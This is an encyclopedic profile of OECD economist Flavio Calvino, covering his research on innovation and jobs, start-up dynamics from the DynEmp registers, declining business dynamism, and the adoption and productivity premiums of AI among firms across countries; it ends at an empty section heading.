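# Flavio Calvino: an economist's work on start-ups, digital technology and the use of AI by firms

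## Training, career and collaborators

Flavio Calvino is a senior economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body through which several dozen mostly rich countries compare statistics and policies. He works in its Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, which studies how research, new technology and business growth affect economies and advises governments on all three. He leads a team there on firms, digital transformation and the spread of technology. His early research was about how new firms create jobs. He now mostly measures which firms use digital tools and artificial intelligence (AI), and whether those firms are more productive.

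Economists call the first of these subjects firm dynamics, meaning how firms enter the market, grow, shrink and close, and the jobs this creates and destroys. National totals don't show most of this movement. A country's total employment may stay the same even though incumbents, the firms already operating when a new firm enters the market, have lost 100,000 jobs and start-ups have gained as many. To see such changes, researchers need microdata (records on individual firms or workers), which statistical offices usually keep confidential.

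### Education and thesis

Calvino earned a bachelor's and a master's degree at Bocconi University in Milan and a second master's at Copenhagen Business School. He then completed a dual doctorate in economics at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa and the Paris School of Economics, at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne.

Calvino wrote his thesis, *Employment dynamics and Innovation* (2016), at Sant'Anna under Giovanni Dosi, a leading figure in evolutionary economics. Economists in this school see an economy as many different firms that learn, compete and displace one another, and they doubt that markets reach equilibrium on their own. The thesis covers innovation and jobs, the jobs that surviving start-ups add in different countries, the effect of national policies on entrants and incumbents, and the volatility of firms' employment growth.

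The innovation part led to two journal articles. One is a survey of other people's research, and the other is Calvino's own study of Spanish manufacturers.

### How an economy may win back lost jobs

Calvino wrote the survey with Maria Enrica Virgillito, a fellow doctoral student. Virgillito's curriculum vitae lists a 2016 doctorate from Sant'Anna, also under Dosi (Virgillito, 2024). The survey came out as a working paper in March 2016 and in the *Journal of Economic Surveys* in 2018.

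A firm that installs labour-saving machinery needs fewer people for the same output. Economists have disagreed about whether displaced workers will find jobs elsewhere since at least the early nineteenth century, when David Ricardo defended workers' suspicion of machines as sound economics. Neoclassical economists expect prices, wages and interest rates to adjust until these workers have jobs again, while Keynesian and evolutionary economists see no guarantee of that. Both camps argue over the same "compensation mechanisms", the channels through which jobs might return. In *The Innovation-Employment nexus*, Calvino and Virgillito (2016) describe six of these mechanisms and explain why each may fail.

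| Mechanism | How jobs return | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | The industry that builds the machines hires | Machine-builders automate too; a machine that only replaces an obsolete one adds no work |
| Lower prices | Cheaper production lowers prices, and customers buy more | Weak competition; demand that barely responds to price; the lost spending of dismissed workers |
| Lower wages | Unemployment pushes pay down, and firms hire more | Firms seldom give up a technique they have mastered because labour has become cheaper |
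| New investment | Firms invest the extra profit they earn before prices fall | The money goes into more labour-saving equipment, or into share buybacks |
| Higher incomes | Workers obtain part of the gain as pay and spend it | Weaker unions and individual bargaining |
| New products | New goods create new demand | The new product replaces an old one; one industry's product is another's labour-saving tool |

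Marco Vivarelli tested all the mechanisms together in 1995, using data for Italy and the United States from 1960 to 1988. Falling prices did the most to restore employment in both countries, but they made up for only part of the loss, and falling wages did not offset unemployment. A later study that added France and Japan had similar results, with rising incomes also contributing. The evidence is therefore much stronger for some compensation than for automatic and complete compensation.

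Most of the firm-level studies that Calvino and Virgillito reviewed found that firms that sell new or improved goods or services (product innovation) add jobs. The results were mixed for firms that adopt new ways of making or delivering them (process innovation), because a better process cuts the labour needed per unit, but the resulting lower price may increase the number of units sold.

A finding about firms may also not hold for their industry. When a firm cuts its costs and expands, some of its new customers come from rivals, which then shrink. Economists call this business stealing. In French data for 1986 to 1990, Nathalie Greenan and Dominique Guellec found that process innovation did more for employment than product innovation at the innovating firm, but less across the industry. Rupert Harrison and colleagues estimated that business stealing accounted for at most about a third of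 net job growth at product innovators in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom from 1998 to 2000, mostly good years economically.

Calvino and Virgillito also looked for a bridge between firms and industries in an accounting identity. Let Π be a firm's output per worker and *s* its share of the industry's employment. The industry's productivity, AP, is the sum of Π times *s* over all its firms, and its change over a period splits into three parts:

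ΔAP = Σ(ΔΠ × *s*) + Σ(Δ*s* × Π) + Σ(ΔΠ × Δ*s*)

In the first two sums, *s* and Π take their values at the start of the period. The first sum captures firms that become more productive, and the second captures workers who move to firms that were already more productive. The last sum is negative when the firms that raise their productivity lose employment share. In the studies that Calvino and Virgillito compare, it equalled about −45% of productivity growth in Italy and −85% in France, and it was also negative in the United States. Calvino and Virgillito take this as a sign that technical progress saves labour. Some of the negative value is arithmetic, though, because a firm that cuts staff and holds its output steady raises its output per worker. And among American factories that became more productive between 1977 and 1987, those that grew contributed nearly as much to manufacturing productivity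 as those that shrank.

In six European countries between 1995 and 2007, new products were associated with job creation during upswings. During downswings, new products had no significant effect on jobs, and new processes were associated with job losses.

Calvino and Virgillito find that the effect of innovation on jobs varies with what firms introduce, the industry, the country and the phase of the business cycle, and that job gains at one firm can mean job losses at another. Their review leaves out trade, labour law, skills and the economy as a whole, so it cannot establish whether technology lowers total employment.

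### Innovation and employment in Spanish manufacturing

Most earlier studies had measured the effect of innovation on the average firm. Calvino suspected that this missed a good deal, since in most years the typical firm hardly changes size while others grow or shrink fast. In *Technological Innovation and the Distribution of Employment Growth* (2016), he used a yearly official innovation survey to follow 6,561 Spanish manufacturers from 2004 to 2012.

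He counted a firm as a product innovator only if its product was new to the whole market, and as a process innovator if it had introduced a new or significantly improved process. Both measures look back over about two years. His basic equation is:

growth = α × last year's growth + β₁ × product innovation + β₂ × process innovation + β₃ × log(age) + β₄ × group membership + μ + *v*

Growth is the yearly change in the logarithm of employment. Group membership indicates whether the firm belongs to a larger business group, μ is the firm's lasting traits, such as good management, and *v* is everything else. Calvino also allowed for differences between years and, in his main version, between industries.

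An ordinary regression gives biased estimates here because μ affects both this year's growth and last year's. Calvino instead used a dynamic panel method, a form of the generalised method of moments. He subtracted the average of all the firm's later observations from each observation, which removes μ. He then used values from earlier years as instruments, stand-ins that should be unrelated to the remaining error.

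On average, product innovation added about 1.5 percentage points to a firm's yearly employment growth. Process innovation had no effect that Calvino could distinguish from zero. When he split each category, the product effect came from new goods, not new services. Among process innovations, only new auxiliary processes (maintenance, IT, purchasing, accounting) seemed to be associated with higher employment growth, by about one percentage point, and the evidence for this was weaker.

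Calvino then used quantile regression, which estimates the effect at chosen points of the growth distribution instead of at its average. The link between product innovation and growth was 1.8 points at the 15th percentile, where firms grow slowly for their age, industry and other measured traits, compared with 0.3 points at the median and 1.1 points at the 85th percentile. The link for process innovation was strongest among the slow-growing firms, at 3.4 points, and disappeared by the 85th percentile. Calvino tentatively explains its absence among fast-growing firms through the price mechanism: many of these firms are young, and with little market power they may be less able to turn lower costs into lower prices and higher sales.

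The process figures are somewhat doubtful because quantile regression, as Calvino used it, does not remove a firm's lasting traits. A simple regression with the same weakness gives an average process effect of 2.2 points, against 0.4 with the panel method, so well-run firms probably both improve their processes and keep their staff. The product effect differs much less between the two methods, at 1.3 and 1.5 points. It also held up when Calvino measured growth in another way and when he replaced the yes-or-no variable for product innovation with the turnover involved.

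Innovators made up 75% to 79% of the sample in most years up to 2010, roughly twice their share in Spain's regular innovation survey. Most of the firms were incumbents, so the data are of little use for studying entry and closure. The period also includes a deep recession. Calvino does not claim that the results hold beyond Spanish manufacturing in those years, and warns against treating them as a forecast of total employment. The journal version, *Technological innovation and the distribution of employment growth* (Calvino, 2019), keeps the main finding on new products.

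### The OECD and his collaborators

Calvino's first OECD paper, on start-ups in different countries, appeared in 2015, a year before he finished his thesis. In a 2022 conference profile, the OECD listed him as an economist working on business and employment dynamics, innovation and digital transformation. In the 2023 profile he was still an economist, and the OECD added the diffusion of AI to his subjects. By late 2024 he was a senior economist and led his present team, according to that year's profile, and the OECD listed him in the same post in 2026.

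His most frequent co-author is Chiara Criscuolo, who heads the Productivity, Innovation and Entrepreneurship Division, to which his team belongs. A profile of Criscuolo from the IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, lists large cross-country microdata projects on employment, productivity and research, and a spell at the World Bank Group between 2024 and 2026. Calvino, Criscuolo and Carlo Menon wrote the start-up papers from DynEmp, the OECD's project on employment in new and old firms. Calvino also wrote *Declining business dynamism* (2020) with Criscuolo and R. Verlhac.

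Angelo Secchi joined Calvino, Criscuolo and Menon for the paper on growth volatility. Secchi has a doctorate from Sant'Anna, has held a chair at Paris 1 and the Paris School of Economics since 2011, and has written many papers on the statistical distribution of firms' growth rates (Secchi, 2022). Calvino's interest in whole distributions belongs to that line of research, and in his Spanish study he thanks Secchi first, for comments on several drafts.

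Calvino's main collaborator on AI is Luca Fontanelli of the University of Brescia. The two wrote *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (2023) and then *AI Users Are Not All Alike*, which compares French firms that buy AI with those that develop it. Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues wrote *Human after all* (2025), on the occupations that matter most for AI adoption. Calvino and Fontanelli's *Decoding AI*, published in the *Eurasian Business Review* in March 2026, examines the different AI technologies that French firms use. By then, *AI Users Are Not All Alike* had circulated as a working paper and *Research Policy* had conditionally accepted it.

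L. Samek and M. Squicciarini were among Calvino's co-authors on *Identifying and characterising AI adopters* (2022), and both wrote a 2023 paper with him and H. Dernis on identifying AI firms from online data. Samek and Dernis also worked with him on AI patents and on ranking industries by their AI intensity. D. Haerle has been a co-author since 2025, on *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* and other papers. H. Costa wrote with him on job quality in young firms, and with him and Haerle on *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (2026).

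### Principal publications

| Year | Title | Co-authors | Journal or series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The Innovation-Employment nexus | Virgillito | *Journal of Economic Surveys* |
| 2018 | A cross-country analysis of start-up employment dynamics | Criscuolo, Menon | *Industrial and Corporate Change* |
| 2018 | Growth volatility and size | Criscuolo, Menon, Secchi | *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* |
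| 2019 | Technological innovation and the distribution of employment growth | None | *Industrial and Corporate Change* |
| 2020 | Declining business dynamism | Criscuolo, Verlhac | OECD Science, Technology and Industry Policy Papers |
| 2022 | Identifying and characterising AI adopters | Samek, Squicciarini, Morris | OECD Science, Technology and Industry Working Papers |
| 2023 | A portrait of AI adopters across countries | Fontanelli | OECD Science, Technology and Industry Working Papers |
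| 2024 | AI Users Are Not All Alike | Fontanelli | CESifo Working Papers |
| 2025 | Human after all | Fontanelli, Criscuolo, Nesta, Verdolini | *Labour Economics* |
| 2025 | Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology? | Haerle, Liu | OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers |
| 2026 | Decoding AI | Fontanelli | *Eurasian Business Review* |
| 2026 | Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI | Costa, Haerle | OECD Science, Technology and Industry Working Papers |

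## New firms and jobs: evidence from business registers

Calvino's Spanish study covered mostly established firms in one country. To study start-ups and compare countries, economists need business registers, which are official records, often built from tax or social security filings, that list nearly every firm and its number of employees. Confidentiality laws generally prevent researchers from merging registers from different countries. The OECD set up DynEmp (short for "dynamics of employment") to get around this restriction. Criscuolo, Peter Gal and Menon published its first results in 2014, and Calvino's papers start with the second version of the database, in 2015.

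### How DynEmp works

DynEmp relies on distributed microdata analysis, in which experts in each country run the same statistical program on their own confidential data and return only aggregated results. Eric Bartelsman and colleagues had proposed the approach in 2004. The OECD describes the process roughly as follows:

1. OECD economists write the program, including code that evens out differences between national registers.
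2. In each country, someone with access to the register runs it, usually at a statistical office or a research institute.
3. The program sorts firms into cells. One cell might hold manufacturers that had 10 to 49 employees and were three to five years old in 2004.
4. For each cell, the program calculates figures such as the number of firms, their total employment and their average growth.
5. The national expert makes sure that the output meets local confidentiality rules and sends it to the OECD, which checks it with the countries involved.

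Every country applies the same definitions to data that cover almost all its firms, including very small ones. Commercial company databases are much harder to compare across countries.

The drawback is that OECD researchers never see the pooled firm records. They can't look up the firms behind a strange result, and any question that the program didn't cover requires a new round of data collection. The registers also still differ. Criscuolo, Gal and Menon (2014) presented the first results, for 18 countries from 2001 to 2011, in *The Dynamics of Employment Growth*. They called the results experimental and urged caution in comparing countries, because some registers identify the birth and death of firms better than others. A merger, for example, can look like the birth of a new firm. The third version of the database, which covers 16 OECD countries plus Brazil and Costa Rica from 2001 to 2015,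 separates truly new firms from those that result from mergers and acquisitions.

The 2014 results showed that among small and medium-sized firms, young firms (those up to five years old) created jobs, while older ones tended to shed them. This corrected a common belief that small firms create most jobs. Young firms added more jobs than they lost even during the financial crisis, although it hit them harder than it hit older firms. Most of their contribution came from firms starting up rather than from later growth. The share of start-ups among all firms was already falling in every country studied before the crisis.

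### Four terms behind the jobs in new firms

Two countries may get the same number of jobs from new firms for quite different reasons. Calvino, Criscuolo and Menon separated these reasons in *Cross-country evidence on start-up dynamics* (2015), which also formed part of the work on start-ups in Calvino's thesis, and again in a journal article on 19 countries, *A cross-country analysis of start-up employment dynamics* (2018). They split the contribution of new firms into four terms:

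jobs from new firms ÷ total employment = start-up ratio × average size at entry × survival share × growth of survivors

The start-up ratio here is the number of entrants per existing worker. Growth is the survivors' employment at the end of the period divided by their employment at entry. The multiplication is exact only if the survival share counts jobs instead of firms, as the share of all entrants' initial jobs that were in surviving firms. This equals the share of firms that survived if survivors had the same average size at entry as all entrants.

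Here is an invented example with two economies of 100,000 workers each:

| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Workers per entrant | 3 | 3 |
| Share surviving | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Growth of survivors | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Jobs at the end of the period | 2,700 | 2,700 |

In both economies new firms add jobs equal to 2.7% of the workforce, but B already has more entrants, and they grow less. B's government might therefore do better to find out why its young firms stay small than to subsidise the founding of still more firms. For this reason, Calvino, Criscuolo and Menon recommend the method to policymakers as a diagnostic tool.

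Survival rates differed less between countries than the number of firms entering, their size at entry or the growth of survivors, so most of the difference between countries has to come from those three factors. Just over 60% of new firms were still operating after three years, about 50% after five and just over 40% after seven. In most countries, firms were most likely to close at the age of two, and the risk declined steadily after that.

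The growth term is an average, and few firms grow at that rate. The large majority of surviving micro start-ups (those with fewer than ten employees) did not grow, and a tiny proportion created a disproportionate number of the jobs. In economy A, the 600 survivors could reach an average growth of 1.5 if 540 stayed at three workers and the other 60 grew to 18. The first round of DynEmp had found a similar pattern. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, Criscuolo, Gal and Menon reported that only about 2% to 9% of micro start-ups grew past ten employees within three years. Those firms accounted for between 21% (Japan) and 50% (Sweden) of the net jobs that all micro start-ups added.

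Differences in growth also show up in the size of mature firms. Start-ups were fairly similar in size across countries, but the average old manufacturing firm in France was half the size of its American equivalent. Criscuolo, Gal and Menon thought barriers to growth might be part of the reason, and that low barriers to entry might also help by letting founders start small and experiment.

### Do national policies hold start-ups back?

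If new firms grow much more in some countries than in others, policy is an obvious possible explanation, but it is hard to test because countries differ in many other ways. In *No Country for Young Firms?* (2016), Calvino, Criscuolo and Menon partly addressed this problem by comparing entrants with incumbents in the same country, industry and period.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that start-ups grow by 8% a year and incumbents by 3% in a country with fast bankruptcy courts, while in a country with slow courts they grow by 4% and 2%. Start-ups then grow faster than incumbents by five percentage points in the first country and two in the second. A recession or a slump in demand for the industry's products would not explain this difference if it slowed start-ups and incumbents equally.

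Calvino, Criscuolo and Menon found that national policies and business conditions affected start-ups systematically more than incumbents. These effects on start-ups were stronger in volatile industries and in industries where some firms grow much faster than others. They identified timely bankruptcy procedures and strong contract enforcement as key to a dynamic start-up environment. Both findings are plausible, because founders and lenders lose more when a new business fails if bankruptcy takes years, and a new firm with no reputation probably depends more than an established one on courts to make customers pay.

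The evidence that these policies cause differences in growth is only moderate. The comparison removes the influence of anything that affects entrants and incumbents equally, but not of a national trait that particularly hurts start-ups and tends to accompany slow courts. Scarce bank credit could be such a trait, since young firms rely heavily on outside finance. The comparison also can't detect harm that a policy does equally to both groups, because the gap between them would stay the same. The paper refers to "links" between policies and growth, and in its summary the OECD claims only that policies are likely to explain some of the differences between countries.

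### Growth volatility and firm size

Start-ups are mostly small, and small firms tend to grow less steadily than large ones. Earlier estimates of this difference came mainly from large listed companies, often in the United States. *Growth volatility and size* (2018), by Calvino, Criscuolo, Menon and Secchi, provided the first systematic cross-country comparison, using DynEmp data for 20 countries.

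They measured a firm's growth in year *t* as the change in its employment, *S*, divided by the average of the two years' employment:

*R* = (*S*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁) ÷ ½(*S*ₜ + *S*ₜ₋₁)

This measure treats growth and decline symmetrically. A firm that goes from 10 to 15 workers grows by 40%, and if it then goes back to 10, it shrinks by 40%. (Ordinary percentages would give +50% and −33%.) A firm's volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of *R* over several years, three in the main version. For each cell of firms, the DynEmp program averages σ, giving more weight to larger firms. The four economists then estimated this equation separately for each country:

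log σ = α + β × log *S* + error

The two logarithms imply that volatility is proportional to *S* raised to the power β. In manufacturing, β averaged −0.18, so a firm that was 10% larger had about 1.8% lower volatility. The average was −0.12 in services, where the estimates for Italy and Turkey were not statistically significant. Allowing for sampling error, 17 of the 20 countries had values between −0.24 and −0.16 in manufacturing. β did not vary systematically with a country's GDP or the strictness of its employment protection. Firm age explained little of the relation between size and volatility, although older firms tended to have less volatile growth.

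The value of β helps to distinguish between theories of what a large firm is. If a firm consisted of many units of equal size with independent fortunes, good and bad luck would largely cancel out. β would then be −0.5, and a firm 100 times larger would be only a tenth as volatile. With a β of −0.18, it is 44% as volatile. This could be because the units are connected in some way, or because a few are much bigger than the rest. It could also be because larger firms operate in more markets, but the number of markets rises more slowly than size.

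The link between firm size and volatility also matters for the whole economy. In some economies a few firms are so large that their individual troubles move national output, an idea the economist Xavier Gabaix developed in 2011. The more volatility falls with size, the weaker this effect is.

Calvino and his co-authors had direct access to French firm records, so they could check whether using cells instead of individual firms distorts the result. The cells gave a β of −0.27 and the individual firms −0.26. For firms with ten or more employees, the gap was wider, with −0.23 from the cells and −0.30 from the individual firms. Within narrower French industries, β ranged from −0.36 to −0.20 in manufacturing and from −0.41 to −0.10 in services. The DynEmp cells separate only manufacturing from services, so the similarity between countries may hide much variation between industries.

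Calvino and colleagues interpret β as a correlation, not as the effect of becoming larger. Their sample also leaves out firms that closed during the period. This probably didn't distort the result much, since β was still −0.17 over five years and −0.16 over seven, when more firms had closed. A newer result is a bigger problem for the single scaling relation. In *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025) returned to French manufacturers and found two regimes, in which volatility falls steeply with size among small firms and then flattens. If that holds in other countries, −0.18 is an average of two different slopes.

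### Declining business dynamism

The first round of DynEmp had already shown that start-up rates were falling. Calvino, Criscuolo and Verlhac examined the trend in *Declining business dynamism* (2020), using data on 18 countries and 22 industries over about two decades. Researchers who study this trend measure job reallocation as well as entry rates. Job reallocation is the number of jobs that firms create plus the number they destroy, as a share of employment. If firms in an economy of 100,000 workers create 12,000 jobs in a year and destroy 12,000, total employment doesn't change, but the job reallocation rate is 24%.

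Calvino, Criscuolo and Verlhac found that business dynamism fell mainly because it declined within narrowly defined industries, rather than because workers moved to industries where firms open and close less often. The decline was steady in each country even after they accounted for the business cycle, so the financial crisis alone can't explain it. According to the Inter-American Development Bank, DynEmp data for 2000 to 2015 also show falls in job reallocation and firm entry in Brazil and Costa Rica.

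Later data also show the decline in business dynamism, which is now one of the best-established findings in the field. The OECD's *Diagnosis and policy action for sustainable and inclusive productivity growth* (2024) extended the analysis to 2018 for 16 countries and found that entry, job reallocation and young firms' share of employment had all continued to decline. New business registrations surged in many countries in 2021, after the first shock of the pandemic, but the surge was fading by 2022. The OECD's *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026* (2026) extended the series to 2022 for 12 countries and again reported declining dynamism. In research outside the OECD, Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025) collected their own data for *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* and found that job reallocation had fallen after 2000 in all 19 European countries they studied, again mainly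 within industries.

Its causes are less certain. Calvino, Criscuolo and Verlhac mainly emphasise market structure and differences between firms. They also found a role for digital technology, globalisation, demographic change and investment in intangibles (assets such as software, data and brands). These factors have developed together for decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Economists also disagree about what explains the market structure. Some think that technology favours the leading firms, which can afford their own software and can use patents to stop rivals from catching up, while others blame weaker enforcement of competition law. The 2020 paper recommends lowering barriers to entry and to the spread of knowledge, and helping firms use new technology. These measures would make sense under either explanation.

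### From start-ups to digital technology

To test the role of digital technology, Calvino needed a measure of how digital each industry is. A single indicator can mislead, since a car factory may have many robots and sell nothing online, while a travel agency may do the reverse. In *A taxonomy of digital intensive sectors* (2018), Calvino, Criscuolo, L. Marcolin and Squicciarini therefore combined several indicators for 36 industries between 2001 and 2015:

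- investment in computing and communications equipment and in software
- purchases of digital goods and services from other firms
- robots per employee
- the share of IT specialists among employees
- the share of sales made online

Calvino and his co-authors ranked the industries on each indicator and on all of them together, then divided the overall ranking into four groups, from low to high digital intensity. He later helped build a similar taxonomy for AI, published in 2024.

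Calvino and Criscuolo, in *Business dynamics and digitalisation* (2019), combined this measure with DynEmp data for 15 countries. Digital-intensive industries, especially services, were on average more dynamic than the rest of the economy, but their dynamism had also declined more, particularly after 2001. One possible explanation is that digital technology at first makes it easy to start a firm and later helps successful firms stay ahead. Another is that young industries settle down as they mature, whatever technology they use. Large differences between countries remained, which Calvino and Criscuolo relate to institutions and policies.

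The taxonomy gives every firm in an industry the same label. A law firm that still works on paper is rated as digital as a competitor that has automated most of its research, and register data on employment don't show the difference between them.

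## Which firms use AI: evidence from official surveys

Official technology surveys can distinguish between those two law firms because each firm answers for itself. Statistical offices run most of these surveys, usually among firms with ten or more workers. Each firm reports whether it uses each technology on a list, such as AI, cloud computing or robots. It also gives its industry, workforce and turnover, and some surveys ask whether it employs IT specialists and whether it bought its AI or built it.

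The survey answers are coarse, so a firm trying out one chatbot and a firm running its warehouses with machine learning both count as AI adopters. Most surveys don't ask when a firm first used a technology, and the sample changes from year to year except for the largest firms, so researchers can rarely compare the same firm before and after it adopts AI.

Calvino and his co-authors study these surveys with distributed microdata analysis, the method they used for business registers. They wrote the first program, AI diffuse, for *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (2023), which covers 11 countries. In it, Calvino and Fontanelli found that AI use was most common in information and communication technology (ICT) and professional services, among large firms and, to some extent, among young ones. AI users tended to be more productive, especially the largest, but their skills, fast internet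 connections and other digital tools seemed critical to this advantage.

Digital Diffuse extends the method to 15 countries and five technologies: AI, big data analysis, the internet of things (connected devices that collect and exchange data), robotics and 3D printing. The program also uses company accounts and employee records where countries have them (Calvino, 2026, slides). The main results are in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (2026), by Calvino, Costa and Haerle. The data run from 2017 to 2023 and largely miss the boom in generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). Differences between countries may also reflect differences in the surveys. For example, the Korean data end in 2019, and the Japanese survey covers only machine learning.

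### Which firms adopt AI

Between 4% and 10% of firms used AI in the recent data, compared with about 25% for big data analysis and the internet of things. The ICT sector had the highest rate of AI use in every country except Germany, where it came second to professional and scientific services.

Large firms could be ahead simply because they are in the right industries. To check this, Calvino, Costa and Haerle estimated the following equation for each country:

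AI use = β₀ + β₁ × size class + β₂ × age class + industry + year + error

Firms with at least 250 workers were on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms of similar age in the same industry with 10 to 19 workers. The gap ranged from 5 points in Korea to 37 in Belgium. This fits the idea that AI has fixed costs, such as preparing data, which a large firm can spread over more sales. Among firms of similar size, age had no consistent effect across countries, which weakens the 2023 finding on young firms.

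The three economists then added measures of human capital (a firm's skills and training) and technological capital (its other digital tools and connections). Firms that used a larger share of the other listed digital technologies were more likely to use AI in every country with data, the most consistent result among these measures. In France, firms whose share was ten percentage points higher were about five percentage points more likely to use AI. Firms with IT specialists were more likely to use AI in all but one of the countries with data, and firms that trained their other staff in IT were more likely to do so in about half.

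Firms with a larger share of graduates were also more likely to use AI. In Denmark, a firm where 40% of the staff had degrees was about five percentage points more likely to use AI than a similar firm where 30% did. The difference was 2.4 points in the Netherlands and 1.5 in Portugal.

Firms also tend to use some technologies together. For each country, Calvino, Costa and Haerle drew a network of technologies, where the link between two technologies is stronger the more firms use both. Cloud computing, fast broadband and software for managing customers and resources were at the centre. They conclude that advanced technologies build on these basic ones. That is plausible, but the networks can't show which technologies came first because they link technologies used in the same year.

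### IT engineers and AI in French firms

The link with skills has a similar problem. IT staff may help a firm adopt AI, or a firm may hire them because it has adopted AI. In *Human after all*, Fontanelli and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by matching the 2018 French technology survey to records on employees' occupations.

Like Calvino in the Spanish study, they used earlier values as instruments, here each firm's staffing in 2011, when French firms hardly used AI. They first predicted each firm's 2018 share of ICT engineers, and of five other occupational groups, from the 2011 shares, and then estimated how AI use varies with the predicted shares. Hiring that resulted from AI can't influence the prediction, because it happened after 2011.

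ICT engineers were the only group with a significant effect on AI use. Increasing their share by ten percentage points raised the probability that a firm used AI by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect appeared in services but not in manufacturing, and among firms that bought AI as well as those that developed it. From 2010 to 2018, the share of ICT engineers did not grow faster at firms that later used AI than at other firms, which is some evidence that AI users had not been hiring in preparation.

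The instrument deals well with reverse causation but less well with firms' lasting traits. A firm with technically minded managers in 2011 probably hired more engineers then and was quicker to try AI later. Fontanelli and colleagues found similar results when they left out the most productive firms, the largest firms or the ICT sector, so a few exceptional companies don't explain the finding.

They also calculated how many more ICT engineers French firms would need if every non-user of AI had the same share of these engineers in its workforce as the AI users in its sector. The total was about 215,000, more than half the number that these firms already employed. For the tenth of non-users most likely to adopt AI, the total was about 45,000. France trains roughly 5,500 ICT engineers a year, so training even 45,000 would take about eight years.

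The larger number, 215,000 engineers, reflects how differently AI users and other firms are staffed. It is a poor guide to what wider adoption would require, since the paper estimates that hiring all those engineers would raise the average probability of using AI by only half a percentage point.

### The productivity premium

To compare the productivity of adopters and other firms, Calvino, Costa and Haerle estimated a second equation:

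log(turnover per worker) = β₀ + β₁ × AI use + β₂ × size class + β₃ × age class + industry + year + error

Here β₁ is the productivity premium, the percentage by which adopters' output per worker exceeds that of otherwise similar firms. It was statistically significant in ten of the 14 countries with data. The exceptions were Israel, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Among the ten, it ranged from 7.7% in France to 31% in Belgium. If similar non-adopters have a turnover of €200,000 per worker, adopters would have about €215,400 in France and €262,000 in Belgium. (These percentages are the raw coefficients. Because the equation uses logarithms, the exact premiums are about 8% and 36%, and the Belgian figure would be nearer €273,000.)

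Turnover is a rough measure of output, since it includes the value of goods that a firm buys and resells. Value added excludes them, but only Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal had suitable data. Estimates using value added tended to be smaller, though still significant in the Netherlands and Portugal.

Most of the premiums disappeared when Calvino, Costa and Haerle added human and technological capital to the equation. AI lost more of them than big data analysis or robotics did:

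| Technology | Countries with a premium | Countries that keep it after the additions |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 of 14 | 2 |
| Big data analysis | 10 of 11 | 6 |
| Internet of things | 9 of 11 | 4 |
| Robotics | 9 of 11 | 6 |
| 3D printing | 2 of 11 | 1 |

With the added controls, the French AI premium fell from 7.7% to 0.4% and the Dutch one from 16.5% to 1.4%. Only Belgium (20%) and Italy (7%) kept a significant premium. Neither country had usable data on IT skills, so their added controls covered only the share of other digital technologies. A fuller set might have reduced their premiums further. No significant premium remained in Canada, Estonia and the Netherlands, which had data on skills, broadband and other technologies.

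The most likely explanation is selection, meaning that firms that are already strong are more likely to adopt AI. This can produce a premium even if AI has no effect on turnover. Suppose an economy has 500 highly digital firms with a turnover of €220,000 per worker and 500 less digital firms with €180,000. If 100 of the highly digital firms and 25 of the less digital ones use AI, the average is €212,000 for adopters and about €198,000 for non-adopters, a premium of 7%. The premium disappears when adopters are compared with non-adopters in the same group.

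The estimates are too imprecise to prove that AI has no effect. Their standard errors give a 95% range of roughly −6% to +7% for France and −3% to +6% for the Netherlands, so a useful gain is still possible.

The added controls may also absorb part of AI's effect. If a firm trains its staff and moves to cloud computing because it wants to use AI, any gain that comes through the training or the cloud counts towards those controls instead of AI. The data are also early, and some economists expect productivity to follow a "J-curve" after a major new technology arrives, stagnating or falling while firms reorganise and rising only later.

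### Buyers and developers

Some adopters can also gain from AI even if the average for all adopters doesn't show it. In *AI Users Are Not All Alike*, Calvino and Fontanelli used the same French survey for 2018 to compare firms that buy AI with firms that develop it. About 10% of French firms bought AI and 3% developed it, and about half the developers also bought it.

Firms that bought AI were larger than other firms, but their IT skills, connections and digital tools explained this difference. Firms that developed it were larger and younger even after Calvino and Fontanelli allowed for these factors. The first version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity* (2023), also found that firms that gave IT training to staff who weren't IT specialists were more likely to buy AI, while firms that had IT specialists were more likely to develop it.

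The link between AI use and productivity disappeared for AI users as a whole once Calvino and Fontanelli accounted for these assets and for firms' earlier productivity. It remained for developers, and also held in a model that estimates the choice to develop AI and the firm's productivity together, so that unmeasured traits can affect both. They take this as a sign that AI made developers more productive, and suggest that buyers may need more time to invest in skills and fit AI into their work.

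This is the best evidence in Calvino's survey research that AI raises productivity, but it covers a small group of firms in one country in 2018. Few firms developed AI in-house then, and those that did may have had strengths that even the joint model did not account for.

### Causal studies by other economists

Research designed to isolate the effect of AI mostly points to modest gains. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank estimated that AI raised firms' labour productivity by 4%. A December 2025 study of Irish firms found small, delayed gains.

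A gain of 4% is about half the French premium and a small fraction of the Belgian one, which supports Calvino's view that selection explains much of the difference between adopters and other firms. It is also within the 95% ranges for France and the Netherlands, so there could be a real effect of that size in both countries even though the premium disappears.

Frederic Warzynski, a Danish contributor to Digital Diffuse, estimates a similar direct gain in value added, around 3%, in a forthcoming paper that Calvino, Costa and Haerle summarise. Both technical and non-technical workers also contributed more to output at firms that used AI. In 2025, Kristina McElheran and colleagues also found a delay, with industrial AI reducing productivity in the short term before bringing benefits.

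Earlier studies disagreed more. Dirk Czarnitzki and colleagues found a positive effect on productivity in Germany, while Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant link between AI use and labour productivity in the United States. Together, these studies suggest that a small average gain is more likely than none, but that gains vary widely between firms and take an unknown amount of time to appear.

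### What French firms use AI for

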